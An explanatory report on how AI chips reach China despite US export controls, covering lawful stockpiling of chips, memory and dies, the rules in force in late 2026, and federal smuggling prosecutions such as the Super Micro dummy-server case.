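# Covert Accumulation of AI Chips: Stockpiling, Smuggling and Diversion

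## AI chips, export controls and the ways to build up a hidden supply

Covert accumulation of AI chips happens when a state, or the firms inside it, build up a supply of chips without other governments knowing. An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as the H100 made by the American company Nvidia. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022, and nearly all the public evidence about hidden supplies comes from the trade that developed in response. Covert accumulation also matters for an international agreement to limit AI, which nobody has tried yet, because a state that signed one might hide some of its chips.

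### What the chips do and who handles them

An AI chip multiplies large tables of numbers very fast, and training a model means repeating that operation many times. At its peak, an H100 performs just under 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At that speed, a single H100 would need roughly 1,600 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a round figure used here for illustration. A hundred thousand H100s together would need a little under six days at peak speed, but more like a few weeks in practice, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. Answering one user's question with the finished model takes far less work, but a popular service answers questions from millions of people around the clock.

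A state would have to hide a large number of chips for them to matter, and a few hundred would be very little. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks computing power, reports in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that the US lab xAI had computing power comparable to 660,000 H100s at the end of 2025. That was about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of around 22 million H100 equivalents.

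Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs), prints the circuits on silicon wafers, using machines from suppliers such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Memory makers, mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply stacks of fast memory, which a packaging plant mounts beside the processor. Server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Asus build the finished chips into servers, often eight to a machine. The server maker or a distributor then sells the servers to a data centre operator, which uses them itself or rents them out.

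The supply chain starts with a handful of companies that make the processors and memory and know how many they have made. Once servers leave the factory, they can pass through many hands, and a seller may have a buyer's name and delivery address without knowing who will use the machines. The largest alleged cases of diversion involve this later stage. Diversion could also begin at the foundry, where a front company could order chips on behalf of a restricted designer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, therefore presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS narrowed the ways a manufacturer can do this in November 2026.

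### Adding up unlike chips

Chips of different generations differ so much in strength that a bare count means little. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power equal to one H100. Epoch AI bases the conversion on dense 8-bit operations per second, where "dense" means that the figure leaves out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. Its list of cases converts 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, into 126 H100-equivalents, or 0.315 each. The same list implies a factor of about 2.5 for the B200, a chip of the later Blackwell generation. An invented batch of 1,700 chips then works out like this:

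| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1,000 | 0.315 | 315 |
| H100 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| B200 | 200 | 2.5 | 500 |
| Whole batch | 1,700 | | 1,315 |

The B200s make up 12% of the chips in this batch and 38% of its computing power. An inspector who found every A100 and H100 but no B200s would have accounted for 88% of the chips and only 62% of the computing power.

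The H100-equivalent ignores memory, although the speed at which a chip can fetch data often determines how well it runs a trained model. Nvidia's H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, but it also counts as one H100-equivalent. US regulators measure this class of chip by memory bandwidth and by "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. An H100's TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800, so TPP thresholds convert fairly easily into H100-equivalents.

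### US controls on China since 2022

Earlier US measures targeted chipmaking equipment and particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted advanced chips as a class, based on their technical characteristics. Manufacturers can respond to this kind of control by designing chips that fall just below the threshold, and in October 2023 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the rules. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's trade-law summary, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS kept the licence requirement for the whole of China, adjusted the parameters that decide whether a chip is restricted, and required exporters to notify it before selling certain chips that fell slightly short of the threshold.

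Nvidia developed another chip, the H20, to comply, and Chinese firms bought it in quantity. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted those sales by requiring a licence. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration reversed itself three months later and assured Nvidia that shipments could resume. By then the Chinese government had its own objections, and it restricted H20 imports. Epoch AI notes that sales therefore did not resume, even though Washington now allowed them.

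Much the same happened with the far stronger H200. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could have it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such exports, but it would now review applications case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. As conditions of approval, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the exporter had shipped to US customers, the Chinese recipient had to screen its remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from every shipment. Chips made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States, where they would presumably incur a 25% import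 tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In August China let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licences. US licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling the H200 to China in November. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) adds that Beijing had already been refusing most deliveries, and cites Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise,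 who says this is because it prefers to build demand for Chinese chips.

### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the latest change the same week. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, extends the controls from selling chips to renting them out. It also adds licence requirements for five countries where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced. Together with the January rule, it sets the current controls as follows.

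| Transaction | US rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips to China | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal |
| H200-class chips from the US to China or Macau | Licence needed; BIS decides case by case |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese company's premises in a third country | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, except for companies with a US headquarters or parent, subject to reporting |
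| Advanced chips for a data centre that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence needed; BIS decides case by case |

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s or 300 B200s, far fewer than the number used to train leading models. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several sites, because BIS adds up the TPP of data centres that are linked to work as one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those run by online shops and social media companies, are exempt. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

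Congress may soon tighten export controls through three bills, none of which is law yet. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the bills, which congressional leaders were attaching to the annual defence act in early December. The AI Overwatch Act would ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment.

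### Four terms and three hard cases

Stockpiling is lawfully buying more chips or components than needed now, in expectation of a ban or limit. Smuggling is moving chips into a country in breach of an export control. Diversion is sending chips to a different user or place from the one declared to the seller or the government. Remote access is renting computing power over a network while the chips stay abroad.

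Smuggling and diversion often occur in the same transaction. A company in Singapore that buys servers, names itself as the user and ships them on to Shanghai has diverted them by sending them somewhere undeclared and smuggled them by getting them into China. Diversion can also happen without smuggling, as when a company moves servers from a declared data centre to an undeclared one across town.

A Chinese firm that buys a chip the day before a ban does so lawfully, and the chip is not hidden, because the seller has an invoice and customs officers have a record. Whether the purchase counts as stockpiling depends on the firm's needs, so a lab that starts using the chip the following week is not stockpiling. The delivery date can also matter. When the November 2026 rule took effect, BIS allowed 30 days, on conditions, for shipments already on their way. Morrison Foerster point out that the new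 data-centre control covers later transfers and changes of use, even by someone who had no part in the original sale. An operator in Thailand that bought chips freely in 2025 would need a licence to turn them over to Chinese customers in 2027 if it went above the threshold.

A chip that a Chinese firm rents in Malaysia is harder to classify. It has not entered China, so nobody has smuggled it, and if the owner told the seller the truth about its customers, nobody has diverted it either. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Whether a rental needs a licence now depends on the number of chips and their use. A new contract for 500 H100s falls below the threshold, but one for 5,000 needs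 a licence unless the chips are used only to recommend things such as videos or shoes. The legal status of earlier rentals is less settled than it looks, because BIS made claims about it in the November rule that Morrison Foerster call contestable.

A chip in Malaysia that a foreign customer rents still counts as part of Malaysia's stock, so Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its smuggling estimates. The owner can cut the customer off, and a state that relied on rented chips would lose them in a crisis. It would keep any models it had trained on them, which it could copy home over the network.

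An owner can also hide a working chip by falsely recording it as scrapped. If the chip stays in the same place with the same user, and nobody bought it ahead of a ban or carried it over a border, none of the four terms fits. They describe ways of getting computing power, and the owner already has this chip. If the owner reports sending the chip to a recycler but actually passes it to another company, that is diversion.

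### Hidden from whom?

A chip can be hidden from an exporting government that bans its sale, or from treaty partners who have agreed to declare what they hold. The documented cases all involve hiding chips from exporting governments. In March 2026, for example, the US Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of Super Micro, alleging that they diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*.

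To hide chips from an exporter, a buyer mostly has to hide the sale. The buyer must deceive the manufacturer and the exporting government until the chips arrive, and perhaps through one or two inspections at the declared address. After that, the buyer has less need for secrecy. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, according to Epoch AI, and dealers there are visible enough for journalists to find and interview. Private firms and brokers can carry out the entire operation for profit, whether or not the Chinese state has asked them to.

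To hide a chip from treaty partners, a state would have to conceal the chip itself for as long as the agreement lasted. The state would control its own customs service and company registers, but its partners would presumably have negotiated some right to inspect. The range of chips at issue would also be wider than under export controls. Nvidia built the H20 to comply with US rules, and Chinese firms could buy it openly until April 2025, but a treaty could require China to declare its H20s and the chips its own industry makes. No such agreement exists for AI chips, so there is no record of anyone cheating on one.

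The same chip can be kept secret in both ways, first from American export authorities and later from the other parties to an agreement. American records of a diverted server end at the false address, for example in Singapore or Malaysia. If China later joined an agreement and declared only the chips it had obtained openly, the other parties could tell from those records that a server was missing, but not which country should have declared it.

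## Stockpiling chips and components before a ban takes effect

A company that expects to lose access to a product has good reason to buy more of it now. It will have supplies its rivals can no longer get if the ban comes, and it would probably have needed them even without a ban. In 2024 CXMT, China's largest memory maker, bought years' worth of manufacturing tools because it expected the US government to blacklist it. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), CXMT had the tools by September 2025 and still had not been blacklisted. Sellers also gain, because they can charge extra for rush orders.

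A buyer can get roughly what suppliers have in stock plus what they can make and ship before the deadline. The amount therefore depends heavily on the time between a limit's announcement and its enforcement. In practice, buyers have longer than that, because they can start stockpiling as soon as they expect a limit.

### Chips bought while they were legal

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade, is the parent company of the AI lab DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the fund had 100 AI chips in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when the A100 was the most advanced AI chip available. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had that many.

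High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that he wanted to run larger experiments. If that was his only reason for buying A100s, High-Flyer was buying chips to use rather than stockpiling them. Either way, the United States banned sales of the A100 to China in October 2022, and when DeepSeek started work in 2023, its parent company, High-Flyer, already had thousands of them. They were equivalent to about 3,150 H100s, which is a small number by today's standards.

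The October 2022 rule also left a gap that allowed a year of lawful buying. It restricted only chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia's chips contain tiny fuses that the company can blow after manufacture to switch off faulty parts. It blew fuses on A100s to slow their connections to below the threshold, left their processing power unchanged, and sold them to China as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100, took a little more redesign. US officials had assumed that Nvidia would need years to develop a compliant chip. The government understood its mistake by December 2022, according to former officials who spoke to CSIS, but did not block the two chips until October 2023.

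Over those twelve months Nvidia reported more than $9 billion in sales to China, including some chips that have little to do with AI. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven of those months, according to IFP (the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank). DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million H800 chip-hours to train V3, the model that made the company known among researchers. SemiAnalysis believes that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 10,000 H800s, enough to do that training in under 12 days. As long as Chinese firms could buy these chips legally, they had almost no reason to smuggle the originals.

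The H20 followed the same pattern on a larger scale. China imported almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, between the chip's launch in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025, according to Epoch AI. That spring, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had orders pending for another 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. IFP called on the US government to stop the shipments, and the licence requirement stopped them shortly afterwards.

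The order works out at about $12,300 per chip, so $18 billion would have bought about 1.46 million H20s, each equal to 0.15 of an H100. The pending order would then have added up to 195,000 H100-equivalents, less any chips Nvidia shipped in time. These figures understate the H20's usefulness, because it has fast memory and IFP rates it 20% faster than an H100 at running a finished model. It is hard to say how much of this buying was stockpiling, because all three customers run large online services and purchase orders don't show whether the chips will go into a data centre or a warehouse.

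### Huawei's supply of dies

Chinese companies also stockpiled the memory stacks and logic dies that go into AI chips. Logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Huawei designs its own Ascend AI chips, but US controls have cut it off from TSMC since 2020.

In October 2024, researchers found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. The US House Select Committee on the CCP reported in 2026 that TSMC had made nearly three million of these dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered them as its own product and then diverted them to Huawei. Government officials told CSIS the number was more than two million, while Patel and colleagues put it above 2.9 million. In a 2026 report on Huawei's chip production, Epoch AI estimates that the wafers cost about $500 million. That is between $170 and $250 per die, depending on the count, a small fraction of the price of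 a finished AI chip. TSMC faces a possible US penalty of $1 billion.

If this account is correct, Huawei got the dies through diversion that began at the foundry. It could not legally have ordered them, and Sophgo allegedly lied to the manufacturer about who the customer was. Huawei still used the dies as a stockpile, drawing on them for most of its AI chips in 2024 and 2025. In January 2025, BIS tried to close this route with a rule that requires foundries to check what they are making and for whom.

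### The rush for memory

Huawei and other Chinese firms bought most of their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) legally, and they had months of warning before the US restricted it. HBM consists of stacked memory dies, and China made almost none of its own in 2024. Chinese companies started stockpiling early that year because they expected a ban. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, according to a Reuters report cited by Asia Times, and most buyers wanted HBM2E, an older generation. In August, Bloomberg reported that the US government was planning controls. BIS announced them on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December.

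Samsung directly supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, and Patel and colleagues estimate that 7 million of those shipped in the four weeks between the ban's announcement and its enforcement. Samsung could sell so many because it had failed to win orders from Western makers of AI chips. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had at least a year's supply, possibly bought in part through shell companies.

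Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip at the time, needs eight of these stacks, so the 7 million stacks from December were enough for 875,000 chips. If BIS had enforced the rule immediately on announcing it, China might have ended up with about 6 million stacks instead of 13 million. That estimate assumes buyers would not have rushed even more in the autumn, though they might well have done so after the August leak. CSIS compares the episode to debating a surprise attack and then deciding to attack without surprise.

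Later rules have come with less notice. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that BIS issued its controls on remote access on 16 November 2026 and put them into effect on 19 November. Three days is too little time to order and ship many servers. But a week before the rule took effect, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cited three unnamed people who said that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve Nvidia computing power in foreign data centres. The companies feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would lead to tighter US rules. Buyers may anticipate a rule even if the government keeps its date secret, although those who act on a guess risk paying for capacity they do not need.

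When several countries supply a product, buyers have more time to stockpile because they can keep ordering until the last country acts. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its controls on chipmaking equipment and expects their governments to pass similar rules. Patel and colleagues find that this often takes six months or never happens, which gives Chinese chipmakers time to order years' worth of equipment. China spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. China's share of ASML's sales of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, the kind it can still buy, rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024.

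### How many chips the parts could make

Each 910C needs two logic dies and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of memory, so Huawei can assemble them from its stockpile only until it runs out of one or the other. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging.

| Stored part | Number | Needed per 910C | 910Cs assembled | Working 910Cs at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies (CSIS) | 2 million | 2 | 1 million | 750,000 |
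| TSMC dies (Patel and colleagues) | 2.9 million | 2 | 1.45 million | 1.09 million |
| Memory stacks (Patel and colleagues) | 13 million | 8 | 1.63 million | 1.22 million |

With these parts alone, Huawei would have run out of dies before it ran out of memory. It also made the simpler 910B, which needs one die and half as much memory as the 910C. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* divides the 2.9 million dies into 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. These chips would need 11.6 million stacks of memory, nearly all that China had bought.

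Memory then became a tighter limit than dies, because the Chinese foundry SMIC learned to make Ascend dies in large numbers while CXMT was only starting to make HBM. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would have enough dies for more than five million 910Cs in 2026, but enough memory for only about 300,000.

Epoch AI has since estimated how much of the memory stockpile was left at the start of 2026:

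- The 13 million stacks held 208 million gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of this, or 166 million, went to Huawei.
- From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. With 20% of chips failing in packaging, these used up about 122 million gigabytes.
- The remaining 45 million gigabytes would go into 350,000 910Cs, of which about 280,000 would work.

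Smuggled memory probably left more of the stockpile unused in 2025, which raises the estimate to 430,000 chips. Huawei should still make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, because half of them will be a new model that uses slower memory, which Chinese factories can supply. The stockpile would be of little use for Huawei's other new model, the 950DT, because its older memory stacks are too small and too slow for that chip.

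Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Huawei has reportedly told some customers to find their own HBM (Stan, 2026, *HBM smuggling*), as one would expect if its own supply were nearly gone.

### When a stockpile counts as covert

Most of these purchases left public traces. Nvidia reports its revenue by region, customs offices record imports, and newspapers wrote about High-Flyer's A100s and Samsung's sales to China. The stockpile of H20s was hardly secret, since a government could have estimated from Nvidia's accounts how many had entered China.

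National totals, however, do not show which company has the chips, where it keeps them, or how many are still in their boxes. SemiAnalysis had to rely on anonymous sources to estimate what DeepSeek owned, even though DeepSeek could have bought most of those chips legally. The totals can also come late. Patel and colleagues published their count of the memory stacks in September 2025, nine months after the rush, and by then Huawei had used a good part of them.

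It makes sense to call a stockpile covert when the governments concerned cannot work out its size and owner from the records they can get. By that definition, the H20 stockpile was open at the national level but partly hidden at the company level. The memory stockpile was partly covert, particularly if Huawei did buy some of it through shell companies. The TSMC dies were covert until October 2024 because the foundry's records listed the wrong customer.

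A stockpile bought openly can later become a covert one. Two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, legally bought American equipment after telling the sellers that they would use it only for less advanced chips. They had too few customers to use all of it, and had bought some only because they expected controls. A source described the approach to CSIS as "buy everything you can, while you can". According to industry sources, they then sold unused machines to SMIC for its most advanced plant, completing the deal in early 2025. Moving the machines there would have required a US licence. The sellers knew about the original purchases, but could not tell from their sales records where the machines are now.

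### What an agreement would inherit

An international agreement to limit AI chips would have to start with the chips that countries already own. In China, these include the A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s that companies bought legally, along with the 1.3 million Ascend chips that Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Nobody kept an international register of these chips at the time, and IFP observed in 2025 that the United States had no effective oversight of where chips went after export. Owners have since been free to resell chips within China, move them or throw them away, so even an honest government might struggle to list them all.

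Treaty negotiations would also give countries months or years of notice that a limit may be coming, and each could buy or build more chips in the meantime. BIS, by contrast, can write a rule privately and enforce it within three days.

Inspectors would need to ask about parts as well as finished chips. By Epoch AI's figures, a count of every finished AI chip in China on 1 January 2026 would have missed enough stored memory for another 430,000 910Cs.

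## Smuggling through shell companies and brokers

Once a ban takes effect, a buyer in China can no longer order restricted chips from the manufacturer, so someone in another country has to place the order. US prosecutors have described how this works in a series of criminal cases since August 2025. The sums involved range from a few million dollars to $2.5 billion, but the schemes look much alike.

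### The chain from order to resale

The buyer in China may be a company that wants to use the chips or a dealer who plans to resell them. The buyer pays a broker, who finds a company in a country where the chips can be shipped without a licence, such as Malaysia or Thailand until November 2026. That company orders servers in its own name and tells the seller it will use them itself. It may be a shell company, with little or no real business, or a working firm with offices and staff. The server maker or distributor checks the customer's claims and ships the servers. A freight forwarder, which arranges transport for other firms, then moves them on to Hong Kong or mainland China, where a dealer can sell them without breaking Chinese law.

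US law also covers re-exports. A server exported legally from the United States to Malaysia still needs a US licence to go on to China, and anyone who knowingly sends it there without one is smuggling.

| Link | What it knows | Check it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer in China | Who will use the chips, but perhaps not where they came from | Licensing, because its name is on no export document |
| Broker | Both the buyer and the company placing the order | Customer screening, because the seller never deals with the buyer |
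| Shell or pass-through company | That it is not the real user | The end-user declaration, and sometimes an inspection of its premises |
| Server maker or distributor | The customer's name, address and stated use | None if the customer has deceived it; its own compliance review if its staff are involved |
| Forwarder | The declared contents and the next address | Customs, if the papers are false |
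| Dealer in China | Stock and prices | None, because the resale is legal there |

Only the broker has to know both the seller and the final buyer. A forwarder who collects sealed boxes of "computer parts" may not know what is in them, and a seller who believed the customer's story has an invoice that looks ordinary. Investigators who start from any one of these companies see only a small part of the chain.

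Payments can reveal a smuggling scheme because someone in China has to pay for the chips. ALX Solutions, a small company near Los Angeles, declared at least 21 shipments to freight forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. According to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, those companies never paid ALX. Firms in Hong Kong and China paid it instead, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024. The freight companies also had no obvious use for AI chips.

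### The Super Micro case

The largest of these prosecutions is against three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. A federal court in Manhattan unsealed their indictment on 19 March 2026. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors charged each of them, but not the company, with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government. The first charge carries up to 20 years in prison and the others up to five each.

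The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, what to order from Super Micro. The company claimed that it would use the servers itself. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them from there to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, although nobody involved had a licence.

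Company-1 was Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer in the financial year that ended in June 2024, when it spent $99.7 million, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*. Prosecutors put its purchases over 2024 and 2025 at about $2.5 billion, so nearly all of them must have come after June 2024.

The $2.5 billion is what Company-1 bought, although news reports often describe all of it as smuggled. The prosecutors' figure for diversion is at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers, which they say went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The total could be much higher, since they also allege that the defendants set up thousands of fake servers to stand in for real ones already sent to China.

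The timing of the $510 million was probably driven by new restrictions that the US government announced in January 2025 and planned to start in May. These were presumably the AI Diffusion Rule, which it later dropped. Liaw allegedly texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" and wrote a few days later that Super Micro could ship "all your 512 x B200" by February. If the allegations are true, the smugglers were rushing to beat a deadline, as the firms that stockpiled memory had done a few months earlier, but the smugglers' purchases were already illegal.

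In another case, described below, a defendant allegedly paid $7.6 million for 27 servers in 2024, or about $280,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers, or 14,500 chips at eight to a server. Servers with B200s cost more, so the number of chips may have been nearer 10,000, but each B200 is equivalent to 2.5 H100s. Depending on the mix, China might have received the equivalent of roughly 15,000 to 25,000 H100s in those few weeks. The American lab xAI had about 30 to 40 times as much at the end of 2025.

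#### Three inspections

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed Company-1's growth, put some shipments on hold and began to audit the customer, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account based on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. For the first audit, in late 2024, Chang allegedly found a "friendly" auditor among Super Micro's own employees. He also allegedly helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

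The second audit, in August 2025, was supposed to be stricter. Prosecutors say that Sun and Chang filled Company-1's warehouses with dummy servers, non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes. As Gerut recounts, Sun planned for about 100 workers, forklift drivers, meals and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. During the audit, Super Micro's compliance employee was allegedly elsewhere, enjoying entertainment Company-1 had paid for. Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

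In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent an officer to check on the servers. Sun and a broker allegedly brought out some of the same dummies and used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they attached to the dummies and their boxes. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. Sun allegedly introduced himself to the officer as "Michael", from Company-1's law firm.

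These inspections seem to have relied heavily on boxes and serial numbers. A serial number is good evidence that a server is present only if the sticker is still on its original machine. The replicas did not work, so an inspector could have exposed them by asking to see a few running, though a customer could plausibly have said that servers still in their packaging were not yet installed.

#### Where the case stands

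Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, lists four counts: the three conspiracy counts from his March indictment and a fourth concerning obstruction of justice. The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

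Liaw has pleaded not guilty. In July, Börse Express' *Super Micro Computer Aktie* (2026) reported that his trial was due to begin on 2 November. Ron Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that the court moved it to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. Chang had not appeared in court by October. Sun has pleaded guilty and may testify against Liaw and Chang, but the allegations about them remain unproven.

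Super Micro says the three men deceived it. It has cut ties with them, and its independent directors opened an investigation. In August 2026 the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

In 2006 Super Micro pleaded guilty in an earlier case involving a similar route. It had illegally exported computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai on six occasions between 2001 and 2003. The fine and two related settlements totaled about $455,000, according to Gerut's figures. Nobody charged Liaw or the other founders in that case.

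### Smaller federal cases

Most of the other American cases involve small companies in the United States that bought chips at home and sent them abroad.

| Company | Alleged period | Scale | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarthMade Computer | 2023–2024 | More than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Owner indicted September 2026 |
| Hao Global | October 2024–May 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempts | US warehouses to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Owner and company pleaded guilty; two others charged |
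| ALX Solutions | October 2022–July 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Singapore and Malaysia | Two people charged August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | September 2023–November 2025 | 400 A100s; two more shipments stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged November 2025 |

Hao Global, a Houston-area company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had falsified shipping papers for Nvidia H100s and H200s and received more than $50 million from China to fund the scheme. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that the investigation led to the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for February 2026.

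Prosecutors charged two more men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in the same investigation. Gong's associates allegedly bought chips through intermediaries who told sellers that the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries to which exports needed no licence. Sales within the United States are not exports, so they need no export licence. Workers at several American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN", and declared the chips as generic computer parts. This disguised the goods themselves, unlike the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, which concealed that the goods were gone. Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, is accused of agreeing to tell the people inspecting the goods not to mention China, and of helping to invent a story to get a detained shipment released.

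Janford Realtor was a Florida company that never handled any real estate. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), two of its owners and two other men used it to buy chips, some of them from an Alabama electronics company that one of the four owned. They allegedly sent 400 A100s to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s. The men received about $3.9 million from China. The A100s that reached China had the computing power of 126 H100s, or about sixteen eight-chip servers.

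The owners of ALX Solutions allegedly founded it shortly after the October 2022 export controls took effect. The case rests partly on a falsely labeled shipment from December 2024 and messages investigators found on the defendants' phones about sending chips to China through Malaysia.

EarthMade is the largest case after Super Micro. Federal agents arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026, a week before Sun's plea. Lui allegedly gave false end users for servers that he sent through Malaysia and Singapore. EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in the first ten months of 2024, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). Twenty-seven servers that cost $7.6 million went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and one of Lui's alleged partners later told a Malaysian official that a buyer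 in China had received them.

EarthMade's payments came from Malaysia, the declared destination. A bank that looked only for money from China would have missed them, although it might still have questioned why shipping companies were buying so many servers.

An FBI official said in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. If prosecutors can prove that, it would be unusually direct evidence that the state was a customer. In most of these cases, the public record shows private intermediaries working for money and contains little information about who ended up with the chips.

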